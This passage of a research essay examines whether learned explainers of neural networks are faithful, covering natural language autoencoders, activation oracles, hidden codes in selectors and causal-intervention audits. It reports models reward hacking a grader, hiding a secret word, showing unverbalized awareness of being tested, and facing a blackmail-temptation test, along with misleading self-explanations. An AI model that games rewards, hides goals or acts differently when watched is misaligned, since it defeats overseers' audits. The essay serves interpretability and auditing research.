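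This test works for the same reason as EVAL-X, which also scores an explainer's output with a model that never trained on that output. The test's weakness is that its clearest results come from tiny models and a fixed vocabulary. Dingeto found a similar pattern with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where 48% of the verbalizer's words were grounded at the lowest threshold but only 6% were true. The released Qwen autoencoder failed differently, because its false details mostly had no effect on the reconstruction. Nobody yet knows whether the largest autoencoders contain private codes, but replacing the reconstructor would test for them more directly than paraphrasing does.

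*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids a co-trained checker during training as well. Its explainer tries to recover the original passage from an activation, and a frozen question-answering model tests whether the recovered text answers questions about that passage. The frozen model can't learn a code, but the explainer can still adapt to that model. With one target model, four rounds of this training raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61, while the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

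### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto concludes that it is better to change the target model than the verbalizer. In a method called RECAP, small linear heads train together with the target model. Each head reads an activation and predicts a fact that a program can check, such as whether a certain word occurred in the recent text. The joint loss is

loss = language-model error + w · head error,

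where w sets the weight of the heads. The second term rewards the target model for keeping the chosen facts in a form that a linear formula can read.

RECAP trains a head jointly with the target model, so the head could adapt to the model in some useless way. Dingeto therefore doesn't count the head's own performance as success, and uses only the results of new probes trained afterward to read the same facts from activations.

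This precaution proved necessary in one experiment with Pythia-160M, where a head had to predict which of 512 words were present. The head reached a low training loss, but a fresh probe found that the training had not made the words readable. The head had learned to always predict "absent", which is right at least 87.5% of the time because the last 64 tokens of a text can contain at most 64 of the 512 words. The low loss was therefore not evidence that the words were readable (premise 4). When Dingeto gave the rare "present" cases more weight, fresh probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for all 512 words.

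In the artificial stories, RECAP made the chosen facts fully readable to fresh probes and barely worsened language prediction. New verbalizers trained on these models stated nearly all of those facts correctly, and none of the five runs developed private codes. The verbalizers still invented the later events, which the activation could not contain, but the reconstruction didn't depend on them.

The results with Pythia-160M were more modest. For 64 chosen words, fresh probes reached 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and any loss in language prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. The verbalizer's stated words were true 44% of the time, up from 6%. The verbalizer stayed well behind the probes even with a better reconstructor and several other changes, so much of the information in the activation did not reach the text.

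An auditor can use the probe to check the verbalizer. Dingeto tested this against an adversary that replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that lowers the reconstruction score least. The score dropped about 87% less than it would for a random false word, so it was nearly useless for detecting the replacement. The probe still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95 when RECAP was used, but did no better than chance without it. The adversary could edit only the text, not the activation that the probe read.

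RECAP protects only the facts that someone chose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than in an ordinary model. RECAP also has to be part of the target model's training, and when Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. A probe fitted to an earlier version of a model can also stop working as the model trains, even though the information is still there. In these experiments, that happened within 1,500 steps. RECAP shows what an activation contains but not whether the model uses it. Replacing the activations barely changed the model's behaviour, so the facts could be readable and still play almost no part in its answers.

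A probe is also a learned function, but it requires less trust than a verbalizer. It answers one fixed question with a weighted sum, and an auditor can test it on new text where a program can determine the right answer, for example by searching the text for a given word.

### What the verbalizer adds of its own

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so some of what it writes may come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using two older methods that don't include a reconstructor. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary language model, and LIT first trains that model to answer questions about activations.

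They began with tests that earlier researchers had used, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the input. With Llama 3 as both the target and the verbalizer, LIT averaged 64% accuracy. The same model also scored 64% when given only the input text and the question. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has read anything from the activation beyond what is in the input.

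For a stricter test, they trained target models on invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The target models learned these facts, but the verbalizers had never encountered them. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question. In another version, the countries and foods were real but shuffled, so they no longer fitted what the people's names suggested. The verbalizers' answers were apparently guesses based on the names, since they matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

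The reverse experiment is the most damaging. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model, so the activations couldn't contain the facts and a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. LIT answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Even if some of these answers were lucky guesses, the invented names could have come only from the verbalizer's own training.

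An autoencoder has some protection against this, since the reconstruction score rewards the verbalizer for writing things that depend on the activation, but the problem remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a Claude model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its grading system. The model had learned of these flaws from invented documents about a study at Oxford. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though its training text contained none of these documents. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that same model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that its initial parameters contained implicit knowledge of the documents. The study's name may have come from the activation or from those parameters.

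This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy acquired the knowledge from the model. Agents using the autoencoder found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. It matters much more to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at a particular word.

The warm start is another outside influence. Claude's summaries are guesses about what a language model might be processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these summaries introduce unknown biases. Their style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persists through later training, and the content of the explanations can also depend on the warm start. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy but differed in how plausible their descriptions were. This is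 an example of premise 3, because reconstruction accuracy did not distinguish the better explainer from the worse one.

### How far confidence estimates help

If a verbalizer is often wrong, users need to know when to believe it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied this for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In their test, the target model has learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, and the oracle must name it. They tried four oracles on 6,000 samples each, with a list of 20 possible words.

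When the oracles answered freely, they were right between 22% and 43% of the time. The table shows how well different confidence measures separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Confidence measure | AUC over the four oracles |
|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| The auditor lists the 20 words, and the oracle gives each a probability | 0.92–0.96 |

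The confidence number that the oracles wrote was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better measure of confidence, and Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to tune it. Listing the candidates worked best and raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Without the list, the oracles often wrote a general word such as "secret" or "password", even when the activation contained enough information to choose the right answer from the list.

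An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list and no labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest and most important case, and recommend using agreement to decide which answers to check by hand first. But agreement can only expose errors that vary between samples. A verbalizer that had learned to write "mirror" for every compass could give the same false answer in all twenty samples.

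## Reply: test the explanation by causal intervention

Defenders of learned explainers can reply to the regress argument that an explanation can be tested without understanding the explainer, just as a fuel gauge can be tested by draining some fuel and seeing whether the needle drops. If experiments on the model support an explanation's claims, the explainer can stay a black box. The auditor only has to compare the model's outputs before and after a change.

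There are three places to intervene:

- Change the input, and see whether the answer and the explanation move together. If "good" becomes "dull" in a film review, the rating should fall and the selected words should change.
- Change the explanation, and see whether the answer follows. This requires a model that computes its answer from the explanation, or a second network that can turn an edited explanation back into an internal state.
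- Change an internal state, and see whether the explanation reports the change.

### Why a hidden code passes a simple test

The word-counting selector, which keeps one word of a positive review and two of a negative one, does well when an auditor changes the input or the explanation. For "The plot makes no sense", it keeps "The plot". If the auditor rewrites the review as praise, the selection shrinks to one word and the answer turns positive, so the explanation and the answer change together. If the auditor leaves the review alone and deletes "plot" from the selection, the answer also turns positive. The auditor might then conclude that "plot" was the reason for the negative answer.

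Deletion misleads here because it changes two things at once. The predictor's output depends on the values of the kept words, a, and on the mask, v:

ŷ = pred(a, v).

Deleting "plot" both removes a value and changes the mask. A better test holds the selected positions, v, fixed and varies their values, a. The auditor replaces the words in those positions with words that express the opposite opinion, then runs the predictor alone so that the selector can't choose a new mask.

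| Words sent to the predictor | Predictor that reads the words | Predictor that counts them |
|---|---|---|
| "Superb" | positive | positive |
| "Dreadful" | negative | positive |
| "Superb acting" | positive | negative |
| "Dreadful acting" | negative | negative |

Replacing "Superb" with "Dreadful" changes the answer of the predictor that reads the selected words, but not of the one that counts them. Deleting "acting" changes only the counting predictor's answer. A test based only on whether changing the selection changes the answer would therefore rank the wrong model higher.

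The fixed-mask test works because the code is in the selector's choice of mask. If the mask can't vary, any change in the answer must come from the words. The test doesn't need a trained judge, because a person can tell praise from complaint.

The test would miss Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector, which keeps the three words that best support a verdict it has already computed. The selector would pass because its predictor does respond to "gripping" and "tedious". To expose the hidden decision, the auditor has to leave the selected words in the review, change the others, and rerun the whole model.

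### Graph explanations unrelated to the answer

In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) developed a test of this kind for self-explaining graph neural networks (GNNs). In these networks, a selector picks the part of a graph that the predictor receives.

They first prove that such a model can perform its task as well as possible while its explanations have nothing to do with its decisions. Suppose the graph fully determines the label, the selector makes all-or-nothing choices and must keep something, and every graph contains one particular point for each class. The selector can then encode the class in its choice of point, as in Jethani and colleagues' first lemma. For five published designs, no solution has a lower expected loss than this one.

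In their example, each graph has red and blue points, plus exactly one green and one violet point. The label is positive if blue points outnumber red ones. The selector counts the reds and blues, then keeps the violet point if the label is positive and the green one if it is negative. A user would conclude that green and violet matter, although both appear in every graph and so can't distinguish the classes. Another equally good model could use the two colours the other way round.

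Azzolin and colleagues then planted explanations like this in three designs by adding a loss term that rewarded the selector for choosing points they had picked in advance. They used the coloured graphs, handwritten digits, chemical compounds that may cause mutations, and sentences from film reviews. The planted explanations were background pixels for the digits, and for the reviews they were a comma or full stop that appeared in every sentence.

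In 11 of the 12 combinations of design and dataset, the selections matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92%, a measure that counts both missing and extra points. Accuracy never fell more than about two percentage points below its level under ordinary training. For one design, accuracy on the digits rose from 42% to 95%, so hiding the answer in the explanation can make a model easier to train.

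These models make a good test for faithfulness metrics because every explanation is known to be false. The table shows the percentage of planted explanations that each of six metrics rejected, with the range across the three designs.

| Change to the graph (metric) | Colours | Digits | Compounds | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Delete everything else (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
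| Replace everything else with part of another graph (Suf) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Delete random connections outside the explanation (RFid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Alter both parts using the selector's scores (CF) | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| Keep the explanation and any part of the rest (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Each of the five older metrics missed more than 90% of the false explanations for at least one model. The test that deletes the explanation did especially badly on the compounds. The reason Azzolin and colleagues give also explains why the word-counting code passes. The predictor does depend on the coded point, so removing that point changes the answer, even if it had little to do with the selector's decision.

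Their own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), runs the whole model on graphs that contain the explanation plus some of the remaining points and connections, and rejects the explanation if any of these graphs gets a different answer. For example, a model might check whether blue points outnumber red ones in a graph with three red points, two blue ones and a green one, where the explanation is the green point. Deleting everything else leaves no red or blue points, so the answer stays negative and Fid− accepts the explanation. EST also tries graphs in between, and one with the green point, a single red point and both blue ones gets a positive answer, which shows that the explanation left something out.

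Six of the 32 ways to keep or drop the red and blue points change the answer. With 20 red points and five blue ones, only about one in 2,200 does, so an auditor who tries 50 at random will usually find none that do. Azzolin and colleagues used 50 altered graphs per explanation. When they used more, the share of explanations that EST rejected rose to about 65%, while the other metrics either did not improve or levelled off at around 17%.

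A metric could also score well here by rejecting every explanation. To check for this, they trained models whose explanations contained all the relevant features. EST rejected 1% of these explanations on the coloured graphs and between 1% and 7% on the digits. Suf rejected 76% to 93% on the graphs and 35% to 86% on the digits, which makes its 99% in the table much less impressive.

False explanations also appeared when nobody planted them, although the researchers had chosen settings that favoured short explanations. One design, SMGNN, classified the coloured graphs with 98.9% accuracy, but EST rejected 87% of its explanations. In one run, SMGNN selected the green and violet points for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones. On the digits, it reached 87% accuracy but selected background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. In film reviews, however, it selected emotional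 words, and EST rejected only 4%. Training can evidently produce either kind of explanation, and accuracy doesn't show which kind it has produced.

EST can fail to reject explanations that include too much. A design called GSAT selected the entire graph for every film review, and EST rejected none of these explanations because nothing was left to vary. EST can also reject a good explanation if a partial graph is so unusual that the model's answer to it is arbitrary. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms so that fewer users are deceived. That is reasonable for an auditor who can follow up each alarm. The test also doesn't need another learned function to interpret the result.

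### Editing concept scores

In a concept bottleneck, the explanation is a list of scores, and an auditor can overwrite one and recompute the answer. The simple version of this test has the same weakness as deleting a word. In the leaky cat and dog classifier described earlier, a cat gets 0.99 for "fur" and 0.97 for "tail", and the predictor multiplies the difference by 230. Setting "fur" to 0 changes the answer from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog". Because both animals have fur, this shows only that the answer depends on the score, not that it depends on fur.

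The equivalent of holding the mask fixed is to keep only the information each score gives about its concept, for example by rounding every score to 0 or 1. All the scores in the example become 1, the difference is zero, and the classifier gives each animal a probability of one half. Its accuracy came entirely from differences too small to affect anyone's reading of the concepts. However, a score of 0.6 for a blurred photograph may reflect real uncertainty, and rounding discards that too. A small drop in accuracy after rounding is therefore weak evidence of a leak, while a fall to chance is strong evidence.

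Designers can also train a model to respond well to edits of its concept scores, as Espinosa Zarlenga did with his bird classifier. An auditor can't tell from success on such edits how much the model relies on its 500 unnamed numbers when nobody edits the scores. The auditor could find out by swapping the unnamed numbers between photographs while leaving the concept scores unchanged.

### Steering a model by editing text

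A natural language autoencoder makes it possible to edit an explanation written in sentences, because its reconstructor turns text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rhyming couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end on "rabbit":

1. They took the description of the activation at the end of the first line and changed every related word, so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese".
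2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added the difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at that point and let it finish the poem.

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

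A further experiment avoids the objection that adding anything derived from the word "mouse" makes a model more likely to write "mouse". The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, an edit that contained no numbers, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The even-number behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

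Steering is a better check than reconstruction because it tests whether the words carry their ordinary meanings. If the verbalizer and reconstructor shared a private code in which "mirror" meant a compass, editing "mirror" to "compass" would push the activation away from compasses, and the model's behaviour would not match the edited text. Šekrst and Geld point out that only an accurate description predicts what the model will do when someone alters the state it describes. The evidence so far covers a few edits that the researchers chose, so it supports those descriptions but not the verbalizer's output in general.

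### Changing what the model represents

A language model may recognise that it is being tested without writing so, which researchers call unverbalized evaluation awareness. Because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower this awareness, and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions of Opus 4.6 changed to match. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random points in the response, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language model grader found it in any of the descriptions.

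- *Tests or real use.* The descriptions showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model had never written that it was being tested. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work, the grader flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- *Steering.* The researchers added or subtracted a direction in the activations that distinguishes a prompt announcing a test from a similar prompt that doesn't. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
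- *Realistic wording.* Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences were small enough to be chance.

Only steering changes the internal state directly, but it is also the easiest test to pass. If researchers add the concept of a test to an activation, a verbalizer that detects concepts will mention tests, whether or not the model represents its situation as a test. The rewritten prompts are more convincing because they change the likely cause of that representation. Agreement among all three results is decent evidence that the descriptions correspond to something real.

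The percentages mean little on their own. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also missed cases, because on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the idea of being tested appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

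Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more broadly whether explanations report internal changes. They injected 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them. Performance improved through most of the autoencoder's training but got worse after a short extra phase in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This is probably because an injected concept isn't in the text, so the judge would mark a correct report of it as false. An auditor who relied on that judge would have chosen the explainer that was worse at reporting the internal change.

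Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal the cause of an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, and then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark and ran it again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to work this out from the description alone. The judge's scores improved early in training, but neither longer training nor a better autoencoder raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

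### Predicting what a model will do next

That question matters most for explanations that language models write about themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In their test, a model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

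gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

Across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was 43% on a diabetes dataset but 6% on moral dilemmas. Explanations helped on average, but most of the observers' mistakes remained. Hong and Roth (2026) also found a benefit in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which used altered questions in a single domain.

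Mayne and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from a model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But about nine tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so explanations apparently help the observer mostly by giving a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

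Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it swerved. An auditor can tell from these two answers, without a theory of the model's internals, that the principle did not settle the first one.

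Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and used prompt edits to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoders (which break an activation into a few labelled features) did not improve its predictions.

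The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. This fits the result with the black squares. A verbalizer can report what a model represents without identifying which part of it caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead. For them, an explanation is mainly useful for suggesting which edits to try, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy for that.

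### Training explanations to pass

Interventions can be used to train explanations as well as score them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word such as "secretly" into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. Half the insertions changed the answer, so always mentioning the word would earn no extra reward. Training raised the correlation between the word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3.

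Little of this carried over to a different kind of insertion. When the added text was a user's opinion, such as a teacher's belief about the right answer, the Llama model trained on single words reached a correlation of only 0.18, and Qwen3 showed no similar transfer. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which words changed the answer, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels rather than from more honest explanations.

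In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained and tested models' explanations with nearly the same procedure. They blanked out each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, and trained the model to name it. They then scored explanations by blanking out the named word and checking whether the answer changed. On the sentiment of social media posts, the share of explanations that passed this test rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller of two models and from 14% to 26% for the larger. Most other results also improved, though a few got worse.

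Even the explanations Doi and colleagues built for training passed only 30% to 34% of the time on those posts. Most posts presumably have no single word that settles the sentiment, so an honest explainer limited to one word would fail this test about two times in three. The word-counting selector, by contrast, passes a deletion test whenever it keeps two words. Doi and colleagues did find that training on one style of explanation improved others, such as rewriting a sentence to reverse the answer. But they scored every style by editing the text and checking whether the answer changed, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of test.

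According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method in Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) improved results by 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a planted hint, but by only two points on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models on varied edits to real conversations. Those models became better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, including with planted hints they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes another objective that scores an explanation by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour.

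Training on an intervention is legitimate, since an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of edits is worth having. But the test then no longer provides independent evidence. The auditor has to hold back a whole kind of intervention from training, not just some examples, because a model can learn what the test rewards and apply it to new examples of the same kind. Cheah and colleagues did this when they switched from inserted words to opinions.

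### Unnatural inputs and untested cases

Every intervention produces an input or a state that the model might never have encountered otherwise. The model's response may then be arbitrary, or a developer may have arranged it, as Hsia and colleagues did with a program that detected missing words. Mayne and colleagues reduce this risk by taking both cases from real datasets and allowing them to differ in at most two features. For example, a hospital's records will contain two similar patients of different ages, so an auditor can compare them without inventing a patient. But real pairs often differ in ways the dataset doesn't record, and the data may not include some comparisons an auditor wants, such as the same applicant with a different race.

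An auditor also can't test everything. If 300 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the failure rate for similar cases is probably below 1%, but a sample that size can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a lender's model gives false reasons only to applicants from one small district, who make up one in 10,000. A random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including none of them. More tests would help, and so would a reason to look at that district, but the passing results don't give the auditor one.

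## Reply: examine the mechanism of the explainer

Looking inside the explainer could give the auditor that reason. An auditor who has the explainer's parameters can stop its computation partway, read it and alter it, and so doesn't have to judge the explainer by its outputs alone. If part of the lender's explainer responds only to one district, the auditor may find that part without ever sampling an applicant from the district.

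Researchers call this kind of work *mechanistic interpretability*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation leads to the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the network's own. In Rudin's rearrest example, a rule about race could reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, but tracing that model's steps would show that none of them uses race.

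### What a trace can establish

A trace can show which inputs the explainer uses. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented film review, the selector keeps the word "disappointed" because the review mentions Iran. An auditor who traced the score for "disappointed" back through the selector would find that it depends on "Iran". With a verbalizer, the auditor would want to know whether a name in the description came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training.

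A trace can also show whether the explainer computes the answer before it selects anything. The word-counting selector has to, because the answer determines whether it selects one word or two.

For a side head, the auditor can check whether the explanation depends on the same internal features as the answer, without having to decide whether the explanation sounds right. In the pneumonia example, the auditor could remove the information about asthma from the shared layers. If the risk score changes but the sentence about age and breathing doesn't, the sentence leaves out something the answer depends on.

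### A worked check on a small selector

We can use a simple check to look for a hidden verdict in a selector that turns each review into a list of numbers, h, and then uses h to decide which words to keep.

1. Run the selector on a few thousand reviews, and record h and the model's answer for each.
2. Fit a probe, a weighted sum w·h that separates positive answers from negative ones, and measure its accuracy on new reviews.
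3. Remove what the probe found by replacing h with

   h′ = h − ((w·h − m) / ‖w‖²) w,

   where m is the average of w·h over all the reviews. The probe's output is now m for every review.
4. Fit a fresh probe to h′, in case the selector holds a second copy of the answer, and remove that too if the probe succeeds.
5. Let the selector finish its work from h′, and count how many selections change. Repeat this with a random direction in place of w, to see how many change simply because the auditor disturbed the network.

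Here are two made-up selectors to try it on. The first uses the word-counting code. Its h contains the overall verdict, u, which is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint. The selector always keeps the first word of the review, and keeps the second if −4u − 1 is above zero. That score is 3 for a complaint and −5 for praise.

The second selector looks for opinion words. Its h contains two numbers for each word, a sentiment (+1 for "superb", −1 for "dreadful", 0 for "the") and a strength (1, 1 and 0). The selector keeps every word with a strength above 0.5. A probe can recover the answer by adding up the sentiments, although the selector never does this.

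With equal numbers of glowing and scathing reviews, the check gives these results.

| | Word-counting selector | Opinion-word selector |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before removal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy after removal | 50% | 50% |
| Reviews whose selection changes | 50% | 0% |

After the removal, u is 0 for every review, the score for the second word is −1, and the first selector always keeps one word. The second selector's choices depend only on strength, which the removal didn't change.

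A readable answer in the selector's activations is therefore suspicious, because the code can't work without one, but it doesn't prove that there is a code. Any selector that can spot opinion words probably has different activations for "superb" and "dreadful", and a probe can use the difference. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. A probe must be able to read the property, removing it must make the model worse at its task, and inserting it from another input must predictably make the model treat the current input as if it had that property.

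Inserting a verdict is a good extra test. If the auditor copies the verdict u from a complaint into the first selector's run on a rave review, the selector keeps two words of the rave, and the predictor outputs "negative". The same test would work on Zheng and colleagues' disguised three-word selector, which passed the fixed-mask test. On a review that praises the acting and attacks the plot, changing the stored verdict should make the selector switch from keeping words of praise to keeping words of criticism.

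The check can miss a verdict that the selector computes or detect one that it doesn't. A selector might store the verdict in two numbers, each +1 or −1, that have the same sign for praise and opposite signs for complaint. The selector can recover the verdict by multiplying them, but a linear probe would miss it because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates praise from complaint. A false detection could occur if sentiment and strength overlap inside the opinion-word selector. Removing one would then damage the other and change the selections, even though the selector never computed a verdict. Removing a random direction for comparison wouldn't reveal this problem, because it would probably affect neither sentiment nor strength.

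Using the answer isn't always a fault either. In the predict-select-verify design, the answer is fixed before the selector runs, and the selector is meant to find words that support it.

### Activation oracles with a blind spot

Researchers have made a similar check on much larger explainers, called activation oracles. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained them on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts from their activations, and predict the words just before or after a stretch of text. In the game where the target model hints at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used activations.

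Those oracles had trained only on activations from the original model, before anyone taught it a secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse when they trained on the secretive model itself. They made 20 secretive versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, each with one of five hidden words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained an oracle on each version's activations, using the same training questions every time.

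The table shows how often the oracles found the hidden word in versions that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the word game.

| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a version with a different hidden word | 71% | 86% |
| a version with the same hidden word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the model with the secret word "leaf" was bad at finding that word but could still find most others. When Bersia and Gaintseva put both "leaf" and "moon" into one model, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. On models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the gaps between them were smaller.

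The study doesn't establish why the blind spot arose, but the training suggests a reason. A secretive model's activations contain traces of its hidden word even in conversations about something else. The oracle was therefore exposed to traces of "leaf" throughout its training, but none of the standard questions was about the hidden word. Ignoring a constant signal that never helps with the answer would lower the training loss. The oracles started from the original Qwen3-8B, so they hadn't inherited the secretive model's tendency to avoid the word. The secretive model was also frozen while the oracle trained, so an explainer can develop a blind spot without joint training.

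Bersia and Gaintseva located the problem in three steps:

1. They fitted probes to the oracle's own activations near its last layer. The probes identified the hidden word far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing, so the information appeared to have reached the oracle.
2. They applied the oracle's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its earlier layers. They compared the hidden word's rank with its rank in an oracle trained on the original model. The two were close in the early layers, began to separate around the middle and were far apart by the end.
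3. They undid the oracle's training in one block of layers at a time. Each oracle consists of Qwen3-8B plus an adapter, a set of trained changes to its parameters, and they switched the adapter off in some layers while leaving it on in the rest.

Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the hidden word more, and more consistently, than switching it off in any other block. Doing so in the early layers gave no improvement and sometimes made things worse, and doing so in the final layers had no consistent effect. The repair was partial, and Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact computation that suppresses the word.

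The third step is the strongest evidence, because a higher probability for the right word in the oracle's output is harder to dismiss than a successful probe. A probe might succeed by detecting which version of the model an activation came from, since the version determines the hidden word. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this doubt about their probes on the secretive models, and it may also apply to the probes inside the oracles.

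They conclude that the fault lies in how the oracle turns information into words. But the secretive model's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, so layers 18 to 23 are also the first to process them. Part of the fault may lie in this early processing, before the oracle begins to form its answer.

Comparing the answers of several oracles was enough to discover the blind spot, without examining any oracle's internals. Examining one oracle's internals helped to show that the word was suppressed rather than absent, so an auditor could hope to recover it with a probe or a different oracle. The simplest precaution is to use an oracle trained on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

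### Explainers built for inspection

A designer can also make the explainer easier to inspect. Huang and colleagues (2025) pass activations through a sparse concept layer, where only a few concepts are active at a time, before the explainer produces its answer. An auditor can read the list of active concepts, switch one off and see whether the answer changes.

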